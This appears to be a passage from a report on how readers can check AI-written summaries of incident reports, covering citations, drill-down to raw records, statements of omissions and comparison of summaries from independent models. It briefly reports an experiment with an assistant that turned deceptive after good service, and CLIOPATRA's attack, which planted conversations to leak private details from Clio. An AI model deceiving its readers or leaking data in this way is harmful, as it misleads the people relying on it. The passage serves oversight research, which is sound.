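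Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 throughout, though some people did become suspicious. For shorter videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. For longer videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. These increases are modest, given that the deceptive assistant was wrong more than 90% of the time. A real summariser that started to fail would probably make far fewer errors, giving readers less reason to become suspicious.

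Møller and colleagues attribute the result to good service followed by deception. They had no group whose assistant was deceptive from the start, so the experiment can't show how much the good service contributed. But reliance on the assistant did grow from round to round. An agency head who had received a year of accurate briefings would have more reason for trust than someone who had used an assistant for two rounds, and might feel just as sure of the briefings once they began to mislead.

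### What separates the results

The studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different things. Citations raise trust and confidence fairly consistently, though often only a little. Their effect on decisions depends on whether people read the evidence and whether it exposes any mistake the AI made.

Readers can't use a source to catch an AI's mistake unless they open it. People who clicked in Kim's experiment and people who watched in Møller's did better when the AI was wrong. But reading was not enough for the dermatologists. Kim's sources tended to contain the right answer, so participants who found it could see that it conflicted with the AI's. CORA's passages could be on topic without settling the question, and readers then had to notice what was missing, which is harder than noticing a contradiction. Similar partial support was common in Zhang's tests of clinical answers.

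Accurate citations probably do more good than harm, mostly because a minority of readers open them. Poor citations plausibly lead people to accept more errors, but this is less certain because the best evidence is a non-randomised comparison. Settling the question would take the experiment that Chanda and colleagues propose. It would pair correct and incorrect answers with citations that support them, citations that only match the topic, citations that contradict them, or no citations.

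For the incident briefing, this makes the quality of the citations more urgent than their number, so any check before publication should catch citations that match the topic but don't support the claim. It might also help if the head wrote down a view on one or two questions, such as whether valve faults were increasing, before reading the briefing. The head would then have a view to defend if the briefing were wrong, and the agency could measure resistance to the briefing's claims.

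These studies all tested wrong statements, which a source can contradict. If a briefing leaves something out, the citations on the remaining sentences could still make the whole briefing seem more trustworthy without helping readers notice the omission.

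## Drilling down from the summary to the raw records

A link from a sentence to a passage works well when the sentence describes one leak at one site, but nobody will open 600 links to check a sentence that summarizes 600 reports. Drill-down sorts those reports into themes and smaller groups, so the agency head can see how many there are, narrow them down and read a few. It can also lead to reports that no sentence mentions, if the head can browse the themes the briefing left out.

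OpenAI built an early version of this design in 2021 with a model that summarised whole books. It summarised short sections, then combined those summaries into shorter ones until a single summary covered the book. A reader could trace a statement back down through the layers to the original text. Every page of a book has an obvious place in these layers because the pages are in order, but incident reports have no such order, so a model has to invent themes and decide which reports belong to each, and it can do both badly.

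### What the path needs

Each record needs an identifier that never changes. If the software numbered records by their position in a list, adding one late could make old links open the wrong records. Docent, a tool from the non-profit research lab Transluce for examining transcripts of AI agents, gives each agent run an identifier that users can't alter. Clicking an identifier in a table of results opens the transcript, according to *Analysis Plans* in Docent's documentation.

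Every count also needs a denominator. In October 2025, Canada's government asked the public about its AI strategy. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), explains that ISED, the department in charge, used four language models to find themes in more than 64,600 responses from over 11,300 people. The summary reported that respondents had "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* notes that the summary didn't say how many respondents had done so.

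ISED had also published the raw responses, so the journalists at BetaKit, a technology news site, could search them directly. They found keywords for AI's economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and keywords for its harms in 34.6%. This method is crude, since a complaint that ethics rules are holding back business would count as a mention of ethical harms. But it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model, and anyone with the word list can repeat the count. Geist (2026), a law professor, used two other AI tools to help him check the government's summary against 32 published expert reports. He concluded that the summary had softened the experts' advice into "an illusion of consensus".

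Such checks depend on the originals being intact, so the summariser should have permission to read the records but not to edit or delete them. Docent's query language, for example, allows only reading. *Transcripts and AI Observability*, from the data software company Redpanda, describes storage that writes each AI agent's transcript once and keeps it permanently, though this protects a transcript only after it reaches that storage.

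The agency head also needs permission to open the reports. If they have to request each one from the site that filed it, they will have to wait, and the site will know that head office is looking. The agency should settle these access rights before the first briefing.

### From "equipment faults rose" to the reports

Suppose the briefing includes the sentence "Equipment faults rose this week". When the head selects it, the interface shows the counts for equipment faults, and the head works down from those to the raw records. Staff filed only 4,000 reports the week before because of a public holiday.

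| Level | This week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Equipment faults | 600 (12.0%) | 500 (12.5%) |
| Valve faults | 180 (3.6%) | 95 (2.4%) |
| Valve reports that describe an actual fault | 140 (2.8%) | 80 (2.0%) |

The number of equipment faults did rise, but their share of all reports fell slightly. One level down, valves account for 85 of the 100 extra reports, and their share rose by half. The summary would have been more useful if it had mentioned valves instead of equipment in general.

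The head then opens the valve group. In some of the reports, an engineer inspected a valve after a complaint and found nothing wrong. The summariser put these under "valve faults" because they are about that topic, although they count against the claim. A model could label each report "fault", "no fault" or "unclear", which would divide this week's 180 reports into 140, 28 and 12. All three numbers should be links, so that the 28 contradicting reports are as easy to open as the 140 supporting ones.

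There may be more contradicting reports outside the group. A plain text search for "valve" across all 5,000 reports might find another 70 that the summariser had filed elsewhere, including routine inspections that every valve passed. These would also help account for how many valves were inspected, which the percentages can't do. If sites inspected twice as many valves this week, they would probably find more faults even if the valves were no worse. It would then be best to divide the number of faults by the number of inspections, but the head would have to know to ask for that number.

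### Two tools with open records

The British government has built much of the path from summary to raw records for its public consultations. It runs around 600 a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. The tool, Consult, comes from the Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to the Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), Consult generates a list of themes for each question, and officials edit the list. A model then assigns each response to the themes it fits. A dashboard shows how often each theme occurs and lets officials read the original responses. DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's official record, adds that the model gives a reason for each assignment, the text of the responses stays unchanged, and users can edit any output they disagree with.

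Consult also rewords themes to remove any hint of agreement or disagreement, so people on both sides of a question fall under one neutral heading. This would help the agency head too, because a reader who opened a theme called "condition of valves" would find reports of valves in good order alongside reports of faulty ones.

Consult is still being tested on a small number of live consultations, with a wider rollout planned for 2027, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. When officials used Consult's theme-finding software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, the Incubator for AI found that they identified the main themes faster but still had to read every response to write the full report.

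Docent shows more of how an analysis reached its conclusions. A user might ask why one version of an AI agent fails more often than another and receive a report that cites agent runs. Transluce's *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* explains that important decisions about method otherwise get buried in hundreds of lines of logs. Docent therefore displays the whole analysis as a series of steps. Query steps filter and count records without using a model, and reading steps have a model read the records the query selected.

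One example in the documentation has a model summarise the mistakes in each of 100 transcripts, then has a second model sort the summaries into 5 to 10 categories. Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that a step can cite only the items it received directly. The second model's categories can therefore cite only the summaries, and a reader has to go from the category to the summary and then to the transcript. If the first model left a mistake out of its summary, the second couldn't include it, and following the citations wouldn't reveal the gap. The agency head would have the same problem if the briefing's themes came from one-line summaries of reports. It would be worth opening some reports that seem unrelated to a theme, as well as those listed under it.

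A coding agent usually writes the queries, so the query steps still depend partly on AI. A query for reports marked "equipment" would miss a report about equipment if its author had ticked "other". Docent shows each query above its results, which helps an analyst who can read the code, but the agency head would probably need the filter in plain English.

Transluce also advises users to ask a model for data instead of asking it to confirm a hypothesis, because a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if there isn't a real one. For the same reason, the agency should have the model label each report separately, without showing it the week the report came from, and then count the labels with ordinary software instead of asking the model whether valve faults rose.

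### When readers may not open the originals

Some records are too private for most readers to see, a problem Anthropic faced when it wanted to know how people used its Claude models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that summarises each conversation without private details, groups similar conversations, and gives each group a title and short description. It then arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from a broad group such as "writing assistance" to a narrow one such as help with writing a dark comedy. In a test on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category.

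In ordinary use, the analyst can drill down to a group but can't open the conversations in it. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes groups whose descriptions contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that these protections may hide important groups, and that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse. They treat its output as a starting point that needs further validation.

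When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum group size and the privacy check on group descriptions, and the results can be traced to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results, and a small number of designated reviewers can read flagged conversations. In one investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but reviewers looked into the accounts and found that their activity was coordinated.

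The agency could copy this arrangement if its reports contained medical details or the names of whistleblowers. The head would see themes and counts, and a cleared reviewer would open any report the head asked about. The reviewer shouldn't work for the site the report covers, or the head would be depending on an interested party's summary again.

Keeping readers away from the originals doesn't guarantee privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic target conversations and showed that an attacker who planted other conversations could get private medical details to appear in group descriptions. Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, opened a pilot to outside researchers in August 2026, and its external auditors couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit didn't consider this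 kind of attacker. An agency that restricts access therefore gives up a useful check on its summaries for better but incomplete privacy.

### How themes hide records within reach

A reader may never find a record that is only two clicks away. Suppose the 150 near misses all involve a worn hose coupling, but staff describe the problem in different ways, so the summariser puts 60 of the reports under "housekeeping", 50 under "spills" and 40 under "training". The head can open every one of them, but each theme contains hundreds of other reports, and its name doesn't suggest a common fault. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's weaknesses, noting that a broad label can obscure important subtopics and that rare topics may end up in poor groupings.

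A minimum group size can cause software to discard related records that it has split into small groups. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example of Clio's threshold. With that threshold, software would keep a single group of 150 near misses, but would discard them all if it split them by site into five groups of 30.

In the main phase of the Consult evaluation, reviewers checked the themes assigned to 70,738 responses about disability benefits. They added 19,047 assignments and removed 6,498, so by their judgement Consult had left out a suitable theme about three times as often as it had assigned a wrong one. Leaving out a theme is the worse error for drill-down, because a reader who opens a theme can't see which responses are missing from it.

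The reviewers could also choose "None of the above" for a response that raised a topic outside the list, an option that Consult didn't have. They did so for 4.5% of responses. The Incubator for AI takes this as a sign that the list wasn't missing any common theme, which seems reasonable for a consultation. In the incident briefing, however, 4.5% would be 225 reports, enough to include all 150 near misses. The evaluation also checked whether errors changed the ranking of themes, but it left out themes below 5% on the grounds that rare themes have little effect on the overall interpretation. The near misses make up 3% of the reports, so this check would have excluded them.

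The Incubator for AI's headline conclusion, that Consult's themes matched reviewers' choices more often than those choices matched each other, also deserves some caution because reviewers started from Consult's themes and edited them. They left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave the same response identical themes only 65% of the time. When two people edit the same draft separately, each usually ends up closer to the draft than to the other's version. The median review took 19 seconds, so some reviewers may have just accepted what was on the screen. A fairer test would have people assign themes before seeing Consult's.

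Designers can reduce the problem by offering more than one way into the records. If the incident form has a box for near misses, the interface can group reports by that box without using a model. The 150 reports would still be mixed in with the week's other near misses, but the head would have good reason to open that group. The theme list should also have an "unassigned" group that the summariser is free to use, so that it doesn't force unfamiliar reports into the nearest theme. The interface can also offer a random selection of reports, which doesn't depend on the themes.

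### Whether readers follow the path

The best evidence that arrangement helps comes from *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*. Its tool, Summary Verification Space, shows source documents as cards on a large canvas beside the summary. One layout places the most relevant documents closest to the summary and orders them vertically to match its sentences. The other places documents with similar content near each other. The study compared both layouts with a plain list. Each of the 18 participants used all three, with a different collection of 60 documents each time, and all three linked claims to evidence in the same way.

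| Average | List | Arranged by relation to the summary | Arranged by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
| Time in minutes | 12.25 | 8.24 | 10.68 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 6.31 | 6.24 |

More than half of the gain in accuracy came from two of the ten tasks, identifying the topics in the collection and estimating how many documents discussed one of them. Each collection combined 30 documents on each of two broad subjects, such as crime and sport, so the topics were probably easy to see once the documents were arranged by content. A list with theme headings and counts might have done as well, but the study didn't test one. The layouts made little difference when participants had to find claims that the documents contradicted or didn't support.

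That pattern makes sense because a layout shows what a collection covers, but a reader still has to read the evidence to find a contradiction. In a demonstration with 60 business and science articles, the map showed a cluster of 26 documents far from any sentence in the summary. The agency head needs to see this kind of omission, but 26 documents out of 60 are much easier to spot than 150 out of 5,000, especially if the 150 are scattered.

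The researchers also told participants to carry out checking tasks, so the results measure how well people check with a good layout, not how often they would choose to. An older study, *Does Search-Facilitating Technology Improve the Transparency of Financial Reporting?* (Hodge, Kennedy and Maines, 2004), left that choice to its participants, who were nonprofessional investors deciding whether to invest in a company. A company could include the cost of employees' stock options in its main accounts or disclose it only in a footnote. The investors had a search engine that could display figures from the accounts together with the related footnotes, but many never used it.

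When Hodge (2006) submitted the study to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, he wrote in his covering letter that it demonstrated how the technology can enhance investors' ability to acquire and integrate information. He didn't mention in the letter that many participants had ignored the technology. A tool can help the people who use it even if many others ignore it, so a buyer should ask a vendor both how much the tool helps and how many people use it. People are more used to search tools now than in 2004, so the share who ignore them may have fallen. But the low click rates for citations suggest that familiarity isn't enough to make people look at the sources.

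The agency could make drill-down part of an analyst's job so that it doesn't depend on the head's curiosity. Each week, the head could pick one sentence from the briefing, and the analyst would trace it down to the reports and return with the counts at each level and a few reports that contradict it. The analyst should also open a theme that the briefing doesn't mention.

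## Stating what was left out

An analyst can't open a theme that the briefing omits without knowing that the theme exists. A statement below the briefing's 12 sentences could list the omitted themes and count the reports that never reached the summariser. The statement's value depends on what produces it, because software can count missing reports, but a model listing the themes it omitted uses the same judgement that led it to omit them.

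### Why people miss what is missing

In the classic study *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram that sorted the possible causes of a car not starting into seven branches. Six named a cause, such as the battery, the fuel system or vandalism, and the last was "all other problems". People imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a diagram that lacked three of the branches.

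Cars still break down for reasons that a diagram leaves out, so the cases from the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems". Experienced mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did much worse.

The agency head would probably find this harder than the mechanics did. The mechanics were shown a line for "all other problems" and had to put a number on it, but a briefing usually has no such line. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but even they didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

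*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* found that the underestimation arose mainly because causes missing from the diagram didn't come to mind. Unclear categories sometimes added to the problem. The paper also tested whether people trusted whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes, and found that this accounted for none of the underestimation. A line such as "other matters: 880 reports" may therefore do little for the agency head, who would still have to imagine what those matters were, whereas "worn hose couplings: 150 reports" would name a specific problem.

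Consumer researchers call this insensitivity *omission neglect*. According to Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (*Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, 2026), people who do notice a gap often fill it with an inference, which makes them more confident. Something similar could have happened in Glassman's search for the chance of having twins, where the answers left out the rate for women under 35. Glassman and colleagues point out that a reader would probably wrongly assume from everyday experience that the rate was low, perhaps without noticing.

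People can get better at noticing omissions. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that they detect omissions more often when a judgement feels near and concrete than when it feels distant and abstract. A briefing that condenses 5,000 reports from dozens of sites is very abstract, so the head might notice more omissions by asking which faults could injure someone at a particular site next week.

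### Noticing a choice and judging it

Glassman and colleagues use the term *AI-resilient* for interfaces that help people cope with an AI's bad choices. Design guidelines often recommend easy ways to dismiss or correct an AI's output, but people first have to notice that the AI made a choice and have enough context to judge it. Suppose a court gives a judge an AI summary of a case, and the summary omits a detail the judge would consider crucial to understanding the offence. The judge can't object to the omission without reading the case file.

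Another of Glassman's searches turned out better. She looked up the daily dose of folate in pregnancy, and Google showed two answers that differed tenfold. Both answers left out context, but this time the discrepancy led her to open both sources, and she learned that the larger dose was for pregnancies at higher risk of a particular birth defect.

A statement of omissions could give the agency head a similar reason. From "No sentence covers these 150 reports about hose couplings", they could notice the choice to leave those reports out, and with a link to the reports they could judge it. They could not do either from a vague statement such as "This briefing omits some minor events".

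The physicians who tested Epic's summariser complained about two kinds of omission that need different remedies. Some notes were left out because they didn't fit within the tool's input limit, and the software that assembles the input could list those exactly. In other cases, the model read the notes but omitted facts from them, such as the assessment for a kidney transplant. One summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder even though her medication for it had changed. A count of notes read would not have revealed either of these omissions.

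Kahl and colleagues also found that physicians sometimes gave a summary a positive rating and then criticised it in their written comments. An agency that judged its briefings by a thumbs-up button could miss many omissions its readers had noticed.

### What software can count and what a model can only assert

A *computed* statement comes from ordinary software that keeps a log of every report. It counts the reports that arrived, subtracts those the summariser didn't read, and gives the reason for each exclusion. It then checks which of the remaining reports lie behind a sentence in the briefing and groups the rest. For the incident briefing, the result might look like this:

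| Computed by software | This week |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 5,000, from 61 of 64 sites |
| Reports not read | 220 (120 duplicates, 70 unreadable scans, 30 damaged files) |
| Reports read | 4,780 |
| Reports behind the 12 sentences | 3,900 |
| Reports with no sentence | 880, in 14 groups |
| Largest groups with no sentence | Worn hose couplings (150), late paperwork (140), broken lighting (95) |
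| Near-miss box ticked | 430 reports, of which 210 have no sentence |

An *asserted* statement is the model's own account of what it judged unimportant:

> This briefing leaves out routine inspections, housekeeping matters and small events in which nobody was hurt. None of these suggested a wider problem.

The model might produce this statement in good faith. The 150 near misses are small events in which nobody was hurt, so the statement's first sentence covers them, and its second gives the head a reason not to look at them. A model that missed the common fault when writing the briefing would probably miss it again when describing the omissions. A steered summary would probably come with an equally steered account of its omissions.

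A better prompt would help somewhat. It could ask for the five largest patterns the model had excluded, with counts and report numbers so that an analyst could check each one. A model that had identified the coupling problem but left it out for lack of space might then report it. But the summariser shouldn't supply totals, such as how many reports it read, because its answer would be just another assertion.

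Some parts of the computed statement are more reliable than others. The first three rows can be computed from a log alone, but the group names come from a model, which may split related reports or give them a dull label. Whether a report lies "behind" a sentence is also partly a judgement. The table shows how each statement would handle the near misses in different circumstances.

| What happened to the 150 reports | Computed statement | Asserted statement |
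|---|---|---|
| A severity filter removed them | Counts them as excluded for low severity | Can't mention them, because the model never saw them |
| The model read them and the software grouped them together | Names the group and gives its size | Mentions them only if the model noticed the pattern |
| The software scattered them across three themes | Shows an unusual number of unmentioned near misses, but not the common fault | Probably doesn't mention them |
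| A vague sentence seems to cover them | May show nothing | Probably doesn't mention them |

A vague sentence such as "Staff reported a range of minor events without injury" could count as covering all 150 reports and hundreds more. If a vendor trained its summariser to minimise the number of reports that no sentence covers, the model could learn to write sentences like that. The matching rule should therefore require a sentence to mention what the reports in a group have in common, which here would be the couplings.

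People who summarise evidence professionally already report what they leave out. A systematic review, which gathers all the research on a question, normally includes a flow diagram showing how many studies the researchers found, how many were duplicates, how many they excluded at each stage and why, and how many remained. Readers can check that the numbers add up and question the reasons for exclusion.

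US intelligence agencies deal more directly with information that nobody collected. Their standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain the uncertainty behind a judgement, including gaps in their knowledge. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that adapted psychological research on judging incomplete and ambiguous information for CIA analysts. In the incident briefing, the equivalent gap is the three sites that filed nothing. They may have had a quiet week, or their staff may have stopped reporting, and the head should know that the records don't show which.

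### Whether a model can find the gaps

A second model could compare the summary with the records and list what was missing. In 2025, models were poor at even a simple version of this task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on the software changes.

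Three of the models did far better when Fu and colleagues inserted lines from outside the text instead of removing lines, scoring at least 86 on software changes and about 99.5 on poems. They suggest the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each part of a text to other parts, because a gap leaves nothing to attend to. Models also did worse when a smaller share of the lines was missing, which suggests that an omission of 3% would be hard to find.

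These scores are a poor guide to current models. The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still has 2025 models in its top places, with no figures for newer ones. A model that can run code could also solve the task with a standard file-comparison program. But that program wouldn't help with a summary, which rewords its source and is supposed to leave most of it out.

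More recent results on clinical notes are closer to what a briefing needs. Fox and colleagues had found AI judges to be near chance on omissions, but the same judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A system that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones. Both still missed most of the faulty notes. In the study of planted errors that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, although their task was different.

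Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere. A briefing could have the same problem. If one sentence mentioned a leaking hose coupling at the northern site, a checker might mark couplings as covered and ignore the other 149 reports.

Placeholders partly solve this. When Fu and colleagues marked each gap with a phrase such as "missing line", the models' scores rose by 35.7% on average. Nobody can mark the gaps in a summary in advance, but the agency can give every briefing the same headings, including "near misses" and "faults reported by several sites". An empty heading would be easier for a person to notice too. The summariser could still write "nothing significant" there, but an analyst would then have a specific claim to check against the 430 reports that have the box ticked.

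Deciding which omissions matter is also difficult. When two leading models graded the importance of the same clinical details, they agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement reached 0.66 with a written grading guide, though for a different pair of models and different details. The agency should write its own guide instead of asking the model to include whatever is important. For example, the guide could list any fault reported by three or more sites as important, even if nobody was hurt.

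Lin and colleagues instead had a model learn importance from past practice. They trained their tool, OmitEHR, on 5,000 hospital admissions, using the sentences from the notes that clinicians had included in their own summaries. For a new patient, it ranks the sentences in the notes and uses a language model to identify which of the top 100 the AI summary doesn't cover. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents.

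Two clinicians reviewed 250 of the omissions the tool suggested. At least one of them judged 141 (56%) to be clinically meaningful, compared with 33% for a system that asked a language model to judge importance. Both clinicians agreed on only 71, about half of the 141. The share of real omissions the tool finds is unknown because the clinicians reviewed only its suggestions. Checking for everything it had missed would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission.

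The agency could train a similar tool on briefings that its staff wrote before it bought a summariser. But the tool would also learn the staff's habits. If their briefings had mostly ignored near misses, it would rank near misses as unimportant and wouldn't flag the 150 reports. Historical data is more useful for finding routine omissions than for correcting an organisation's blind spots.

A narrower test starts from a fact that somebody already considers important. COVERAGE-TRACE, a method by Karkehabadi and colleagues, changes one fact in the source and measures how much this shifts the probability a model assigns to the existing summary. The shift should be larger if the summary covers the fact. They tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries with four open models and found a useful signal, but it also depended on the summary's wording. The agency could use the method to test whether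 briefings reflect a particular near miss, but not to discover a pattern that nobody had thought to look for.

### Dimming text instead of deleting it

Another option is to leave every word on the screen and make the less important ones paler. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) describes software that does this, built by Ziwei Gu, one of Glassman's co-authors. The software shortens each sentence in stages, keeping every shorter version grammatical. The words left in the shortest version stay darkest, and the rest fade according to their level of detail.

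In the sentence "The hose coupling slipped during refuelling but held until staff closed the valve", the software might keep "The hose coupling slipped" in black and turn the rest grey. A skimming reader gets the main point, and one who wonders how serious the slip was can find the answer without opening anything. Participants in Gu's study began with the darker text to get an overview, and they generally thought the software chose what to fade better than the closest earlier method did. Glassman and colleagues cite the software as an interface that fully meets their standard, and report that people read faster with it and understood just as much.

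Dimming also preserves the original wording, which a summary may change. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) showed the tool to 22 legal professionals, for whom the difference between "will" and "shall" can matter a great deal. Exact wording can also matter in an incident report, such as one in which an engineer wrote that a valve "may" have failed.

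The volume of text limits how much dimming can help. The week's reports contain about 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if dimming let the head skip four-fifths of them, 20 hours of reading would remain. The technique therefore suits individual reports that the head has already decided to open.

But the agency could borrow the idea for the list of themes by showing every group of reports with its size, using black for those in the briefing and grey for the rest. "Worn hose couplings (150)" would then appear in grey. No study has shown that readers would look at it, and some might take the grey to mean they can ignore it.

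### Where a list of omissions falls short

A briefing can account for every report with counts that add up to 5,000, but a list of omitted facts could go on indefinitely, because every report contains dozens of details and a 12-sentence briefing leaves out nearly all of them. But a report counts as covered once a sentence draws on it, even if the sentence omits the report's most important detail. For example, the head could learn that a valve failed but not that the same valve had failed twice before.

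The list is also a summary. It compresses 880 reports into 14 group names, 11 of which don't appear in the sample above. Glassman and colleagues similarly argue that using more AI to flag omissions may help readers catch more of them but adds new choices that somebody has to check. The agency can reduce the problem by printing all 14 names and linking each to its reports. It can also group the same reports by site or by the boxes ticked on the form, which requires no model. An analyst would still have to read some of the reports to judge whether the names were fair.

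A bigger worry is that the statement may reassure people. The head could see that the summariser read 4,780 of 5,000 reports and take 96% as a score for the briefing's completeness. But that figure counts the reports the summariser read, including all 150 near misses in the sample, rather than those the briefing mentions. Sources made people more confident even when the AI's answer was wrong, and a precise account of what a briefing excludes could easily do the same. The agency should leave out the percentage and list the largest unmentioned groups first. It should also show last week's figure beside each one, since the head and staff will soon stop reading a notice that looks the same every week.

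Someone also has to be able to act on the statement. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) argues that source links and explanations can't make up for a reviewer's lack of time, knowledge or authority. The argument is based on discussions among health workers on Reddit, not on observation of anyone using AI, so it is more a plausible theory than a finding. But it fits the agency well. The head can order an inspection of every hose coupling but has little time to examine 14 groups of reports, while an analyst has the time but may not have permission to change the briefing.

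### Whether readers would act on it

No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers of AI summaries act on a statement of what was left out. PaperTrail displayed claims an answer had left out, but its trial tested the whole interface, so it couldn't isolate the effect of that feature.

The nearest evidence is about shoppers. Harvard Business Review's *Missing product information doesn't bother consumers as much as it should* describes experiments in which people were far too forgiving when sellers deliberately withheld relevant information. Even those who noticed the omission might not suspect a motive unless something strongly flagged it. Readers of a briefing from their own staff have less reason to be suspicious than shoppers do, so a small notice at the bottom of the page will probably get about as much attention as citations do.

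The agency could avoid relying on that attention by reserving the briefing's last sentence for a group that the other 11 sentences don't cover. Software would choose the group, and the head would read about it without opening anything. Choosing the largest such group would include the couplings this week, but 11 more reports of late paperwork would have pushed them out. Choosing the group with the most ticked near-miss boxes would be safer, provided the software had grouped the coupling reports together.

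## Comparing summaries from independent models

Another way to catch a missing group is to have a second AI model summarise the same 5,000 reports. If its briefing mentions hose couplings and the first one doesn't, the agency head will see the difference without knowing what to look for. This only works when the two models miss different things, and the evidence suggests that models from different developers are less independent than a buyer might hope.

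### How the comparison works

The agency gives both models the same records. Neither sees the other's draft or notes, because a model that has read a draft may copy its choice of topics. Software then splits the two briefings into claims, pairs claims about the same matter, and displays the differences.

| Result | First briefing | Second briefing | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 140 reports describe a valve fault | Valves failed in 140 reports | Check it like any other claim |
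| Contradiction | The northern leak stayed on site | The northern leak reached a drain | Open the report |
| One briefing only | Nothing | 150 near misses involved worn hose couplings | Open a few of the 150 reports |
| Different emphasis | Minor procedural variations | Staff bypassed a safety lock at three sites | Read the original wording |

A model has to pair the claims, and it can make mistakes. If it paired the claim about couplings with a vague sentence about minor events, the display would not show the most important difference. So the reader should be able to see both full briefings as well as the comparison.

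Many differences between summaries are harmless. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) examined 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same or closely related questions. Some pairs had different main answers, and others had the same answer with more, fewer or different details. The most common difference was in wording alone, which a comparison tool should ignore.

An earlier research tool, *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024), compared several responses from one model. It turned each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's profession?", and found the answer in every response. A reader could then see which responses supported or contradicted the claim. Ten people tried the tool and found it useful for checking text.

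RELIC was designed to catch invented claims, so a claim that appears in only one sample looks suspicious. One participant in an early study for the tool rejected claims that appeared only occasionally, even when nothing contradicted them. An agency head who did the same would dismiss the hose couplings because only one briefing mentioned them. When a claim appears in only one briefing, one model may have invented it or the other may have omitted it, and the reader has to open the records to find out which.

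### Microsoft's Model Council

Microsoft offers a commercial version of this comparison, called Model Council, in Researcher, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes long reports from the web and a customer's own files. According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the March 2026 announcement, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report on the same question. A judge model then writes a "cover letter" on where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each one adds. The reader can still see both full reports. According to Microsoft's user instructions, Model Council is available only to customers in Frontier, an early-access programme.

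The cover letter is another summary, and a busy reader may read it instead of the two reports. It could leave out a point that only one report makes, and it is unlikely to mention anything that both reports omit. The judge may also share the other models' mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used some models' answers to grade other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake.

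Two 12-sentence briefings don't need a cover letter, though two long research reports may. Software can show all 24 sentences on one screen and highlight claims that appear in only one briefing. If the agency does use a judge, the interface should show every unmatched claim in its original wording, not just those the judge selects.

Researcher's default setting, Critique, also uses two models, but the second one reviews and improves the first one's draft. The reader gets a single report, which saves time but hides any disagreement between the models. Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks and found that it scored higher than a single model, with the largest gain in breadth and depth of analysis. The reviewing model may therefore fill some gaps in the first model's draft. Microsoft's announcement includes no comparable results for Model Council, so it doesn't show whether two separate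 reports help more than one reviewed report.

### How often both models miss the same thing

Suppose each model omits the near-miss pattern with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their omissions, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always happen together. Then:

Probability that both omit it = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that both briefings would omit the pattern if their omissions were independent. The second term adds the effect of their tendency to fail together. The table uses *p* = 0.2, so a single briefing would omit the pattern 20% of the time.

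| Correlation (*r*) | Both omit it | Only one omits it | Both include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 24% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 72% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

If the two models' omissions are unrelated, the second briefing reduces the risk of missing the pattern from 20% to 4%, because the second model catches 80% of the cases the first one misses. If the omissions have a correlation of 0.5, the second model catches only 40% of those cases, and the risk falls only to 12%.

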